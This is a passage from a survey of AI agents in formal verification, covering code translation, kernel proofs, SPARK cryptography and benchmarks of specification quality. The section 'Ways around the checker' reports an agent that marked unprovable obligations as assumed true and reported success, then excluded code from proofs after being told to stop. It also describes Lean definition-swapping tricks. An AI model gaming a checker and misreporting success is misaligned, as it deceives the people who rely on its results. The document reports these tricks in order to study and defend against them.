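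The blog Haskell for all argues that any specification precise enough to produce a working program turns into code. Its example is Symphony, an OpenAI program for managing coding agents that comes with a prose specification for other agents to build from. The specification is about a sixth as long as the program and contains lists of database fields, formulas and pseudocode. In the blog's test, Claude Code wrote a Haskell version of Symphony from the specification, but the result had several bugs and stalled on a simple task.

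One attempt in early 2026 is weak evidence about what agents can do now. The argument about length is stronger, but whether it holds depends on the software. It is wrong about sorting, because a two-line specification is enough for any sorting algorithm. It is roughly right about Symphony, because so much of Symphony's behaviour is arbitrary. For example, after a failure Symphony waits 10 seconds before retrying and doubles the wait each time, up to a default limit of five minutes, and a specification can only repeat those numbers.

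Business systems have some properties that can be stated briefly but cover only part of the system's behaviour. Lorica's examples for a payment system are that money can't disappear during a transfer and that nobody pays twice for one transaction.

### Software with no full specification

Some behaviour has no complete description. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, compares a database to a car's engine, a well-engineered part with a simple interface, and a user interface to the car's seat, which has to satisfy guidelines, customers' wishes and taste. There is no formula for a good seat, and Keles thinks user interfaces can't have a single definition of correctness. We can still prove particular facts about a user interface, such as that a keyboard user can reach every button. Keles wants people to stop calling any software "formally verified" without listing which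 properties they proved and what they assumed.

Learned models are hard to specify fully. Engineers train a model to recognise pedestrians because nobody can write a rule for which images contain one, and a full specification would be that rule. Galois' *Formal methods + AI* concludes that most machine-learning models don't lend themselves to formal verification. The code that runs a model is easier to specify because it mostly multiplies matrices, an operation with an exact mathematical definition.

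Other software is correct only if something happens in the physical world. An infusion pump's program can send the right commands to the motor while a blocked tube keeps the drug from reaching the patient. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that nobody has a formal guarantee about how any complex system behaves once it is deployed in the physical world. The Airbus proofs don't contradict this, because they cover errors in the software's calculations and not how the aircraft flies. Engineers can specify a controller against a mathematical model of the machine, but the proof applies to the real machine only to the extent that the model is accurate.

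### The old program as the specification

When AI rewrites an existing program in another language, the old program can serve as a complete specification. The new program must refine the old one, as seL4's C code refines its abstract specification. This works even for tax rules, because nobody has to explain what the program is for. The specification is as long as the old program, but nobody has to read it if users are happy with the old behaviour.

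A program translated from an older one inherits its bugs, and it isn't always clear what counts as a bug. *A Massively Spiffy Yet Delicately Unobtrusive Compression Library*, zlib's home page, lists a change to a function that resets the compressor. The function now also clears the file header, as had always been documented, so programs that relied on the header staying in place need changing. A faithful translation of the earlier version would have contradicted the documentation, while a version based on the documentation would have broken those programs.

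AI agents can already prove that small translations are correct. *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof* (Kim, Ryu and Hong, 2026) starts with 519 C programs, averaging 13 lines, that a language model had translated into Rust. C and Rust share no formal definition, so the researchers compiled both versions into LLVM IR, an intermediate language that compilers for both can produce. An agent then had to prove in Rocq that the Rust version refines the C version. For a loop, this means finding an invariant that links the two programs' variables at the start of each iteration.

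The agents proved 486 of the 519 translations correct. They reported 26 others as wrong, but only three were. In the other 23, the C program did something that C leaves undefined, so any translation would have been acceptable, but the compiled version no longer allowed every behaviour. The remaining seven translations used features that the tool didn't support. Each translation the agents settled took an average of 23 minutes and cost an average of $2.91.

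One of the three real errors appears only with text more than 4 billion characters long. The C program stores the length in a 32-bit number, so for a text of 2³² + 3 characters it records a length of 3 and processes only the first three characters. The Rust version records the same length but goes through the whole text, so it runs past the end of its array and stops. Hardly anyone would want the C program's behaviour, but by this standard the translation is wrong. The other two errors concern what happens when the computer runs out of memory, and Kim and colleagues accept that many people would ignore them.

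A proof like this needs an accurate formal model of the old language. Blain built a tool that translates COBOL into Python and uses a solver to check whether the two can differ. Of 2,345 programs, 782 had at least one result that the solver could check, and it proved 606 of these equivalent. But in a test of an earlier version of the tool, Blain ran 49 of the proved programs written by other people with a real COBOL compiler, and 24 gave a result that disagreed with the proof. The model treats COBOL's numbers as exact and ignores rounding and overflow, which probably explains some of the mismatches. The tool also couldn't fully model any of the 75 programs in two public collections of business software, which use files, databases and loops that it doesn't cover.

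Most AI code translators don't try to prove that a translation behaves the same as the original. *Heimdall* (2026), which translates small Linux kernel programs from C to Rust, requires a formal equivalence check before it accepts a translation. According to the paper, nearly all earlier AI translators from C to Rust rely on tests.

The largest well-documented translation relied on tests too. In May 2026, Claude agents ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig and that the port took 11 days and about $165,000 of computing at list prices. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which owns Bun. At least two separate agents reviewed each piece of code, and the new version had to pass all of Bun's tests, which make more than a million checks, but nobody proved that the two versions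 are equivalent.

Sumner lists 19 known regressions, all since fixed. Several came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. Zig's `assert` always evaluates the expression it checks, while Rust's `debug_assert!` leaves the expression out of release builds, the version users get. One such expression also updated a list of files, so the update ran in debug builds but not in release builds. An attempt to prove the Rust release build equivalent to the Zig code would have failed there.

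The port also copied at least one old bug, an off-by-one array index. A smaller size limit in the new version made the bug reachable. Rust then stopped the program, whereas the fastest Zig builds would have written past the end of the array.

Nineteen regressions is a small number for a program of this size, but these are only the ones people have noticed. A proof was far from feasible. The largest program Kim and colleagues tried, a 312-line image library, took their agent almost 20 hours. At the same rate per line, Bun would take about 34,000 hours, and probably much longer because it runs many things at once and depends on large C++ libraries.

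### Is the intent missing, or only unwritten?

Galois argues that most systems have no precise specification because nobody ever had a complete and consistent idea of what they should do. Its clients tend to offer either two slides or thousands of pages of requirements that don't match the system. When engineers find a mismatch, the client may say that it doesn't matter or that the requirement changed months ago. Clients also often haven't thought about whether the system should allow the unusual behaviours that engineers ask about.

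The best reply is that people have already written down much of what they want, in standards, manuals and tests, and that AI can collect it. Kleppmann expects agents to help translate between ordinary and formal language, and thinks the risk of losing subtleties is manageable. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) describes a system that works out a function's preconditions from its documentation. The system fixes these preconditions before the AI sees the property it has to prove, so the AI can't choose assumptions that make the proof easier. Galois itself now uses AI to turn documents, policies and vulnerability reports into formal specifications for computer networks.

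Both sides can be right, because a requirement that nobody has written down differs from one that nobody has decided. The archive bug in lean-zip came from an unwritten rule. Any engineer would have agreed with the rule, and an AI could probably have suggested it. But nobody has decided how a PDF reader should treat a broken file. An AI can propose an answer, but somebody with authority over the format has to accept it, and then the existing readers have to change. De Moura expects AI to draft specifications, but thinks people will still have to read them and confirm that they express what was meant.

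Few products fall entirely into one class. Chrome as a whole has no full specification, but its encryption, decompression and parsers for many formats could each have one. *The Specification Spectrum* notes that a verified core still has to exchange data with databases, caches and other unverified code. A proof about the core holds only if that code meets the core's preconditions or the core checks them itself.

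## Can AI agents prove whole programs correct?

AI agents can now prove some whole programs correct if they have a specification. The published examples are thousands or tens of thousands of lines long, and many of the longer ones have full functional proofs for only some of their parts. In one of the hardest examples, a multi-core operating-system kernel, experts planned the proof and agents filled in the details.

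### The proof-and-repair loop

To verify software, an agent writes code, annotations or proof steps and runs a checker. If the checker reports errors, the agent revises its work and reruns the checker, often many times, until everything is proved.

Suppose an agent is verifying selection sort and writes a loop invariant with only two clauses: b is a permutation of a, and the first k items of b are in order. An automated verifier can't prove that each round preserves this invariant. It may report a counterexample:

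```
k = 1,   b = 5, 3, 4
```

Both clauses hold here, since a single item is always in order. The next round picks 3, the smallest remaining item, and puts it after the 5, so the first two items are out of order. The program never reaches this state, because its first round would have moved the 3 to the front, but the invariant doesn't rule it out. The agent adds the missing clause, that none of the first k items is larger than any item after them. The counterexample violates this clause, and the proof succeeds.

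A failed proof obligation can also mean the code is wrong. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes agents that sort each failure into one of five kinds: a real bug, a missing precondition or postcondition, a weak loop invariant, a missing statement of what the code leaves unchanged, or a limit of the solver. The agents then try simple repairs, such as narrower number types, before giving the solver more time.

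The checker rejects invented proof steps, which is why Kleppmann considers proofs one of the best uses of language models. If an agent cites a lemma that doesn't exist, the checker reports an unknown name. If the agent states a false lemma, no proof of it will pass.

It also makes unlimited retries safe, which isn't true of tests. Suppose a wrong program has a 1% chance of passing a test suite, and an agent submits *n* different wrong programs. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one passes is

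```
1 − 0.99ⁿ
```

After 300 attempts this is 95%. A kernel without flaws rejects an invalid proof however many times the agent tries.

### Ways around the checker

The kernel confirms only that a theorem follows from certain assumptions. An agent can therefore get a worthless proof accepted if it can change the assumptions, the theorem or the program that people run.

Philipp's agents did the first of these. One agent was working on ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on a secret key, meant to resist quantum computers. When it couldn't prove some of the obligations, it marked them with a command that makes the verifier assume a statement is true, and reported success. Philipp noticed this in review and added a rule against it to the agent's instructions. The agent then began excluding sections of code from the proof. Code that opens network connections legitimately needs this exclusion,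 so a ban wouldn't work and a person still has to look for misuse.

Lean also lets a programmer prove facts about one definition of a function and run a different one in its place. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark with defences against all these tricks. Its grader takes only the parts that the agent was allowed to write, copies them into a fresh version of the project, and rejects any proof that depends on an unapproved axiom. A set of rules and a language model then check for subtler cheating. Of the specifications that the strongest agent failed to complete, 14% failed because the grader rejected them for cheating.

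The first two defences are mechanical and require little effort. When Anthropic had agents write a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a separate tool confirmed that the theorem's statement matched the one in Lean's standard mathematical library, and the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. But a language model that judges whether a definition is suspicious can be wrong, so that part of the defence is less reliable than the proof itself.

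### General coding agents as provers

Most of these results came from ordinary coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, rather than systems built for proof. An early account, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, found that Claude Code could complete many complex steps in a proof assistant by itself but still needed an expert to act as "project manager" for the whole proof.

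Philipp gave the agents a file of instructions on how to write provable code, which began as a report from an AI research tool. After each project, the agent added what it had learned, so the next project started with better instructions. A second file explained how to use Isabelle for the few proof obligations that the automatic solvers couldn't handle. Philipp switched from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 partway through, mainly to save money, and noticed no change in quality.

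A team of agents produced the Fermat proof in a little under two weeks, with about six billion tokens (word fragments) of output. Anthropic again used a general-purpose research model. So a proof's length alone is no longer much of an obstacle. But the agents closely followed Andrew Wiles's published proof, and an unverified program doesn't come with an argument like that.

### From single functions to repositories

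Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues published a benchmark in 2025 for what they call vericoding, in which a model receives a formal specification and must write a program and prove that it meets the specification. Language models solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Part of the difference is probably due to the tools, since Dafny's solver fills in most proof steps automatically, while a Lean proof usually has to spell out more of them.

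Those models are now out of date, and the tasks were mostly single functions. Ye and colleagues released Vero in August 2026 to test agents on larger projects. It has 43 small Lean repositories with 2,705 specifications in total. The team translated 13 of the repositories from other verification languages and 30 from widely used Python libraries. In one mode, the agent writes every function and proves every specification. In the other, it receives working code and writes only the proofs. A repository counts as solved only if the agent proves every specification, because a single unproved one could hide a bug.

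| Agent | Solved, writing code and proofs | Solved, writing proofs only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | 27 of 43 | 25 of 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5, medium effort | 2 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 2 |

The strongest agent proved 87.3% of the individual specifications when it also wrote the code. If its failures had been spread at random, it would have completed an average-sized repository of 63 specifications about once in 5,000 attempts. It actually completed 27 of the 43 repositories, so its failures must have been concentrated in a few hard ones. Ten repositories were not completed by any agent in either mode.

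In the unsolved repositories, the agent typically failed to find a few invariants that a whole group of specifications depended on. For example, a program might store a bank's accounts as a list of account numbers and balances. Proving that a new account starts at zero requires checking only the function that creates it. Proving that a transfer leaves the bank's total unchanged is harder, because if an account number appears twice in the list, the program might subtract the money twice. The proof therefore needs the invariant that no account number appears twice, and every function that changes the list has to preserve it.

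Ye and colleagues found that the agents tended to work on such specifications one at a time. In the 82 projects that agents completed, nearly three-quarters of the lines of proof were in helper lemmas, and 80 of the projects used at least one lemma for several specifications. Specifications that needed no helper lemma in one agent's solution passed 84% of the time in other runs that included writing the code, compared with 51% for those that needed a chain of four or more lemmas.

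Agents sometimes made the proof easier by changing how they wrote the code. In five cases, an agent replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one that met the same specifications. The specifications had no speed requirements, so a company that needed the fast version would not have had a proof of it.

Vero's scores probably understate what agents can do now. Each run had only 90 minutes, and the two Claude models were still writing proofs when time ran out. Stronger models have also come out since. But the agents wrote less code than the word "repository" suggests. The strongest agent's typical solution had 65 lines of code and 1,077 lines of proof. Vero also leaves out concurrent programs, which are among the hardest to verify.

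### A proof of a multi-core kernel

xv6, MIT's teaching kernel, has that kind of concurrency throughout. It has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, about 70% as many as seL4 had in 2009. But it contains a file system and a disk driver, which seL4 leaves to ordinary programs, and it runs on several processor cores at once, which no seL4 proof covers yet. In the verification by Kaashoek and Zeldovich, AI agents helped to write 1.6 million lines of Rocq, or about 240 lines for every line of the kernel.

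The main theorem is about what someone sitting at the console could see:

```
for every run of the machine model in which
    memory holds the compiled kernel at each power-on, and
    the disk holds the original files at the first power-on,
the sequence of power events and console input and output
is one that the specification allows
```

If a user types `echo hello world`, the system may reply only with `hello world` or one of a few listed errors, such as not having enough memory to start the program. If the user saves the word "again" in a file, restarts the machine and searches the file for the letter "a", the only correct answer is "again". The specification covers five commands and ways to combine them. One command runs an unverified program in a sandbox. That program can print anything until the next restart, but it can't corrupt the kernel, and it can change only the files it was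 given access to when it started.

For other commands, the theorem guarantees only that the kernel's invariants still hold. A user who overwrites the shell, the program that reads commands, can make the system useless without violating the theorem. seL4's proof, by contrast, compares every system call with an abstract specification. In xv6, a system call that no verified program uses could presumably return a wrong answer without violating the main theorem, as long as it preserved the invariants.

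The xv6 proof goes further than seL4's proofs in other respects. It covers the boot code and the assembly that switches between programs, both of which seL4's proofs leave out. It also covers the compiled kernel itself, so nobody has to trust the C compiler.

### How the proof handles several cores

Concurrency is hard because the cores' actions can interleave in many orders. Two cores that each take 100 steps can interleave them in about 9 × 10⁵⁸ ways, and the xv6 model has eight cores as well as devices that read and write memory by themselves. Some of these orders cause bugs. If two cores both add 1 to a shared counter that holds 5, each may read the 5 before either writes, and the counter ends at 6 instead of 7.

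Kernels prevent this with locks. A core must take the lock before it touches the counter, and other cores wait until it releases the lock. The proof uses concurrent separation logic, which tracks who owns each piece of memory. For the counter, the invariant is

```
lock = 0, and the lock owns the counter
    or
lock = 1, and the core that took the lock owns the counter
```

The rules of the logic allow only the owner to read or write the counter. While one core owns it, the proof can treat that core's instructions as if no other core existed. A general theorem, proved once, shows that if every part of the kernel follows these rules, the whole system is safe in every possible ordering of the cores' instructions. This lets agents work on one function at a time.

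A second difficulty is that a kernel never finishes, so it has no final result to check. Kaashoek and Zeldovich treat the whole machine as one endless loop. Under a function's specification, it is safe to start the function if it is safe for the processor to continue from the point where the function returns. The caller must prove that continuing from there is safe.

### What the researchers contributed, and what is missing

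The project took 102 days, including building this framework. Even if both researchers worked on it full time, that is about seven person-months. seL4's correctness proof took 11 person-years, not counting the tools that other projects could reuse. The comparison somewhat overstates the agents' advantage, because the xv6 project started from an existing logic framework in Rocq and an official model of the RISC-V processor, while the seL4 team had to build much more for itself.

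The agents also had a lot of guidance. Kaashoek and Zeldovich laid out the overall plan in detail and were heavily involved in designing the abstractions and intermediate specifications. Their prompts contained about three times as much text as their paper. People also guided agents in the Signal proof by Chaudhuri and colleagues and in Leip's x86 project. The xv6 result shows how much agents can speed up specialists in verified systems, but not what a team without specialists could do.

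Zeldovich also co-wrote Anthropic's report on formal verification, and the project used Anthropic's Claude Code. These ties are much less of a concern than they would be for a benchmark score, because the proof is public and anyone can run Rocq on it. The researchers have since moved the whole development from Rocq to Lean, so it no longer depends on a single proof assistant.

While verifying xv6, they found 11 bugs in it, including some that would crash it. They also found one bug in the official RISC-V model and another in the tool that translates this model into Lean. They fixed the kernel's bugs and made a few small changes, such as turning off some unsafe code meant for students' debugging, but otherwise verified xv6 as it was, even though it wasn't designed to be easy to verify.

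The theorem leaves out two important kinds of property. One is liveness, which means that something eventually happens. A kernel that froze at startup without printing anything would satisfy the theorem, since it would never print anything wrong. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that anyone can run xv6 and see it respond, but that doesn't show that it always will. The other is non-interference, the secrecy between programs that seL4's confidentiality theorem covers.

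The memory model also limits the proof, because it assumes that a core's writes to memory become visible to other cores in the order the core made them. RISC-V's rules allow more reordering, so the proof doesn't apply to every legal RISC-V chip.

### Security software in SPARK

Philipp, who works at the German security company secunet, used agents to write a much broader set of programs with weaker guarantees. The collection has 77,700 lines of Ada, most of it in SPARK, the part of the language that the verifier can analyse. It includes encryption, remote login, virtual private networks and a chat program that runs without a general-purpose operating system. The verifier proved 49,280 proof obligations. People wrote one component, a hash map (a table for looking up values by name), so the agents' share is about 75,900 lines and 44,200 obligations.

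| Component | Lines | Strongest proof |
|---|---|---|
| SHA-2 and SHA-3 hashing, AES encryption, X25519 key agreement | Part of a library of 33,100 | Full functional correctness |
| Encryption and signatures that should resist quantum computers | Part of the same library | Absence of run-time errors |
| Certificate authority, which vouches for websites' keys | 17,300 | Functional correctness for reading messages and certificates, absence of run-time errors for the parts that handle signatures |
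| TLS 1.3 secure connections and the chat program | 15,000 | Absence of run-time errors |
| IKEv2, for virtual private networks | 6,700 | Absence of run-time errors |
| SSH, for remote login | 3,800 | Absence of run-time errors |
| Hash map written by people | 1,800 | Full functional correctness |

The full proofs compare the code with a mathematical model that exists only for the verifier. For X25519, this model is arithmetic modulo 2²⁵⁵ − 19. Philipp reached full correctness only where the mathematics was simple enough to model. No communication protocol in the collection has a proof that it follows its standard or keeps messages secret.

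The agents completed every component Philipp asked for, though the SSH, IKEv2 and chat programs are prototypes. The human supervisor gave general directions and reviewed the results, but wrote no code, specifications or proofs for them. ML-KEM, the SSH prototype and FrodoKEM, another quantum-resistant method, together took about 16 hours of supervision and cost €150 in computing.

Philipp estimates that supervising the agent took 20 to 40 times less time than comparable verification by hand. The estimate comes from FrodoKEM alone. A junior developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 hours, for a similar version, while supervising the agent took about six hours, a ratio of 40. Counting the time spent on review and on the instruction file lowers the ratio to about 20. Philipp calls the comparison illustrative. It also covers only proofs that run-time errors are absent, so it doesn't show that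 the time needed for full functional proofs has fallen by the same factor.

### The SSH key that passed every proof

SSH encrypts each session with keys that both computers calculate from a shared secret. The agent swapped two of the ingredients:

```
standard:   key = hash(K, H, X, session)
agent:      key = hash(K, X, H, session)
```

Here K is the shared secret, H is a summary of the messages exchanged so far, and X is a letter that distinguishes one key from another. The verifier proved every obligation. The opening handshake with OpenSSH, the most widely used SSH program, also succeeded, since it depends on H and not on the new keys, but the first encrypted message failed.

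The proof covered only run-time errors, and hashing the inputs in the wrong order doesn't cause one. Testing two copies of the agent's program against each other would probably have missed the mistake too, since both would have calculated the same wrong keys. A one-line specification of the key formula would have exposed it, but only if whoever wrote the specification copied the standard correctly. In this collection, the agents also wrote the specifications, and a person reviewed them.

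The agent's FrodoKEM code had a similar fault. FrodoKEM comes in several sizes, and the code always packed two bits of the message into each number, which is right only for the smallest size. At that size, the code passed both the proof and the standard's official test cases. The test cases for the larger sizes exposed the error.

Philipp concludes that an agent can be trusted only as far as its feedback is strong. For example, the verifier doesn't check for timing leaks, so Philipp added two timing tools to the loop for some of the encryption code and required the agent to pass their tests too. Passing these tests doesn't prove that the code has no timing leaks.

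The proofs also don't cover some of the code, including the source of random numbers and the network connections. Because the proofs are about source code, users still have to trust the compiler, unlike with xv6 or Signal.

### Proofs for zlib and a Python interpreter

According to OpenNET, Anthropic had Claude prove the functional behaviour of two programs, in addition to its no-crash proofs. Claude proved that the first, the Linux kernel's version of zlib, follows RFC 1950, the published standard for the zlib format. Lean-zip's round-trip theorem doesn't show that a program follows the format. Claude also had to work with existing code, so it couldn't choose a design that would make the proof easy.

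RFC 1950 defines the header and checksum around the compressed data, but leaves the compression method, Deflate, to a companion standard. The strength of the theorem therefore depends on how much of Deflate its formal specification includes.

The second program is an interpreter for part of Python, which Claude wrote in Rust and verified with Verus. The proof is harder because Python has no precise written definition. As Andrews and Zhang point out, "Python" in practice means whatever CPython does. Claude could prove that the interpreter matches a formal description of Python, but nobody can prove that the description matches a language defined only by a large C program.

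Anthropic tested that connection by running more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs in both interpreters, which checks whether the specification is right. The results agreed for 99.95% of the programs, and OpenNET reports that the roughly 850 exceptions were known edge cases. The proof covers the Rust source code itself, whereas Cedar's proofs cover a model.

Random programs may rarely trigger Python's strangest cases, such as an object that changes a dictionary during its own lookup. Andrews and Zhang, whose project copies CPython into Lean, look for these cases one function at a time. Their agents, running Claude Opus 5.5, test each copied function on tens of thousands of inputs before proving anything about it. An agent that didn't write the copy must then accept the work.

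By November 2026 the project had 613,318 lines of Lean and 4,071 accepted functions. Its 18,898 theorems and lemmas are about the Lean copies, so only the tests connect them to the C code that people run. The accepted work covers 16% of CPython and 10% of the core that executes programs.

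## Can AI write the specification, and who checks it?

AI can write many specifications correctly, but no tool can confirm that a specification matches what its user wanted. When agents proved whole programs correct, people usually supplied the specifications or reviewed them. If agents write the specifications and nobody reads them, the proof won't reveal mistakes in them.

A proof checker can compare a program with a formal statement, or one formal statement with another. A user's intention isn't a formal statement, and parts of it may be unwritten or undecided. Before a machine could compare the specification with the intention, somebody would have to write the intention down formally, and this second specification could be wrong too.

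More computing power doesn't solve this, because a better model can only guess correctly more often what people intended. *Asking the Right Question* (2026), an essay on using formal methods to oversee AI, concludes that Lean can reduce the human job to checking that the formal statement matches what people meant.

### How a specification goes wrong

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the main faults with a binary search. The function takes a sorted list and a number, and must return the first position where the number occurs, or −1 if it isn't there.

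| Fault in the specification | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The precondition excludes lists with repeated items | A program that fails on repeated items can pass |
| The precondition allows unsorted lists | A correct binary search can't pass |
| The postcondition doesn't allow −1 | A correct program can't pass |
| The postcondition accepts any position of the number | A program that returns the last position can pass |

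A specification that requires too little is harder to catch than one that requires too much, because people investigate when a proof fails but have no reason to look when it succeeds.

A specification is wrong if it requires something the user didn't want, such as never returning −1, and incomplete if it omits a requirement, such as returning the *first* position. In the extreme case, an incomplete specification is vacuous, meaning that every program satisfies it.

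An impossible precondition also makes a specification vacuous, and this can be hard to spot. *FaithformBench* (2026) tests tools that translate informal mathematics into formal statements, partly by giving them false steps. One was that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51, when the right answer is 9 × 5 = 45. One tool, Kimina, translated this as a statement about natural numbers. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the statement is true of every natural number, and Lean would accept a proof of it.

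All four specially trained translation tools in the benchmark often silently "corrected" false steps in this way. General-purpose models did this much less often. A tool that silently "corrected" software requirements would hide the mistakes that users need to see.

### A proof about a model of the code

Even with a good specification, a proof may not be about the program people run. In 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalise the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. Claude wrote descriptions of the code in Lean and sometimes in TLA+, a language for modelling concurrent systems. A couple of short prompts led to 16 pull requests that fixed bugs, some of which depended on timing.

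Some people who replied to Cherny's post concluded that verification now took only a prompt. Others objected that nobody knew what the proofs were about. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, call the backlash "half right". They have an interest in the answer because their employer, Runtime Verification, sells formal verification. They accept that the bugs were real, but note that a Lean version written by Claude is only Claude's interpretation of the code. It could leave out an error path, and the proofs would still succeed.

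Both sides have a point, because finding bugs takes a less accurate model of the code than proving that none remain. When an engineer uses a model to find a possible bug, they can try to reproduce it in the real code, so an inaccurate model leads to some false alarms and missed bugs. But a claim that the code is correct is justified only if the model is accurate in every relevant detail.

Tolmach and Klaus cite SysMoBench, a benchmark whose developers asked Claude to describe how the data store Etcd implements Raft, a protocol for keeping copies of data consistent. Claude essentially reproduced the specification in the original Raft paper. Its answer passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Across leading models, such descriptions scored almost 100% on syntax and about 46% on matching the real code.

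Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating code with fixed rules, because correcting one rule corrects every translation that used it. Differential testing, which Amazon uses for Cedar, is a check that takes less work. The xv6 and Signal proofs are about machine code, so they avoid translating source code.

### How well models write specifications

Early benchmarks used small functions in Lean. *VERINA* (2025) has 189 tasks, and CLEVER, a similar benchmark, has 161. In one VERINA task, a model wrote a precondition that k must be smaller than the number of distinct items in a list, although the task also allowed the two to be equal. A proof that relied on this precondition would guarantee nothing when they are equal.

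Agarwal and colleagues tested how well AI agents write specifications, using 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site. Each agent received a problem in English, documentation for Verus, $2.50 of computing and 75 minutes, and had to write a precondition and a postcondition. The researchers compiled these into ordinary Rust functions and ran them on hidden tests, which included invalid inputs and wrong outputs. Some tests came from "hacks", inputs that contestants had designed to break each other's programs. A specification counted as correct only if it gave the right verdict on every test.

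Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%. The open-weight models reached at most 25.5%, partly because many of their specifications didn't compile. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the best score today is probably higher.

GPT-5.3-Codex often got the specification wrong for problems it could solve. It had written a correct Python program for 153 of 187 problems where its specification had failed and each input had one right answer. Its specifications would have scored 77% if the tests had included only valid inputs and correct outputs, so many of them failed by accepting invalid inputs or wrong outputs.

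*An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower success rate. The researchers asked models to annotate 303 C functions for VeriFast, a verifier for programs that manipulate memory directly, and only 31.4% of the results verified. But the "specifications" in this study include loop invariants, lemmas and other help for the verifier. The study's 60 programs averaged 81 lines of annotations for 43 lines of code. The models preserved the intended preconditions and postconditions in 92% of cases, and 94% of the errors the researchers examined came from poor knowledge of VeriFast. The 31.4% is therefore a poor measure of how often models misunderstand what a program is for.

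Memory rules are easier to specify because they depend less on a program's purpose. Galois' *Escaping Isla Nublar* describes a tool that asks a language model which memory each C function may use, then tests the answer by running the function. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, succeeded on its first attempt for 28 of 31 functions.

Many benchmarks supply a correct specification before asking for code, which hides the effect of a bad one. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (Qian, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead has the model write code against its own specification. Its benchmark, VeriCodeBench, has 400 problems in C, Java, Rust and Python. A solver checks whether the model's specification covers every requirement on a hidden list. The model solves a problem only if its specification passes this check and its code verifies.

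Qian and colleagues found that self-written specifications were a major bottleneck. More detailed specifications didn't necessarily lead to more verified programs, since each extra requirement gives the model something else to prove. So if developers judge agents by how many of their programs pass verification, an agent can score higher by specifying less.

### What "verified" can leave out

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) show in *Verified but Vacuous* that a high acceptance rate can mean little. They reproduced an earlier system that turns English requests into Dafny programs and then into Python. Using Claude Opus 4.7, they ran it ten times on each of the 164 short programming problems in HumanEval. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs.

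But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. Dafny had checked that these programs were well formed and would terminate, among other things, but not that they returned the right answer. So at most 5.3% of the accepted programs could have had a functional proof. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that used a definition from the accompanying specification, though that figure could understate the number of useful proofs, because a postcondition can be meaningful without using such a definition.

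Claude was following the example in its prompt, not gaming the verifier. The prompt was copied from the earlier system, and its example had no postcondition. The example instead listed some expected results, which Dafny assumes during the proof and checks only when the program runs. Most of the programs did work, with 92.6% passing HumanEval's standard tests, but the label "verified" added very little to what those tests had shown.

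The researchers' own system, VCG, rejects a component unless a postcondition refers to its specification. Emergence AI's *VCG*, the developer's account of the system, explains that an internal audit had found no such reference in about 27% of the components that Dafny accepted. The new rule can't tell whether the specification is any good. For a function that should return the largest number in a list, Vempaty and colleagues give this example:

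```
MaxCorrect(a, result):   result ≥ 0
```

A function that always returns 0 passes, even for the list 5, 3, 7. VCG's fully verified programs failed hidden tests 11.5% and 14.8% of the time on two sets of Rust problems. Errors in the tests or in the translation to Rust could explain some of these failures, but Emergence AI considers misread requirements the system's main problem.

Correct programs can have bad specifications too. On one set of problems, VCG produced 1,316 programs that were verified and passed the tests. Vempaty and colleagues then checked the specifications, for instance by testing whether the postconditions rejected wrong answers. Only 535, or 41%, passed these checks.

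In *VerusEval*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 7,081 Rust programs that Verus had accepted, all with specifications written by older models. They checked each specification for vacuity, ran it on examples, and tried to prove it equivalent to a reference. Only 42.3% passed all three checks. Some of the rest may be correct, because a failed equivalence check may only mean that the solver failed to find a proof. For about 24% of the accepted programs, there was stronger evidence that the specification was wrong, such as an example it misclassified.

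### Ways to test a specification

*Running the specification on examples* takes little effort, but the examples must include wrong outputs. It also misses a lot. In Wang and colleagues' study, only 63% of the specifications that passed every example were provably equivalent to the reference. The researchers also made 943 small, known changes to good specifications, and the examples exposed 82% of the changes.

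The examples missed all 72 changes that made a postcondition too strict. Suppose a specification for sorting customers by surname wrongly requires customers with the same surname to stay in their original order. If the program that generated the example outputs happens to keep that order, every example satisfies the extra requirement.

*Change the program.* If a deliberately broken program still meets the specification, the specification is too weak. This function returns the largest item in a non-empty list:

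```
largest(a):
    m := a[0]
    for i = 1, ..., |a| − 1:
        if a[i] > m:   m := a[i]
    return m

Specification:   for all i,   result ≥ a[i]
```

Three small changes, called mutations, give these results:

| Mutation | Result for 5, 3, 7 | Meets the specification? |
|---|---|---|
| Replace `a[i] > m` with `a[i] < m` | 3 | No |
| Replace `return m` with `return m + 1` | 8 | Yes |
| Replace `a[i] > m` with `a[i] ≥ m` | 7 | Yes |

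The wrong answer of 8 passes because the specification never requires the result to be in the list. Adding "result = a[i] for some i" fixes this. The program with `≥` still passes, as it should, because it always returns the same answer as the original. So someone has to decide whether each surviving mutation is harmless.

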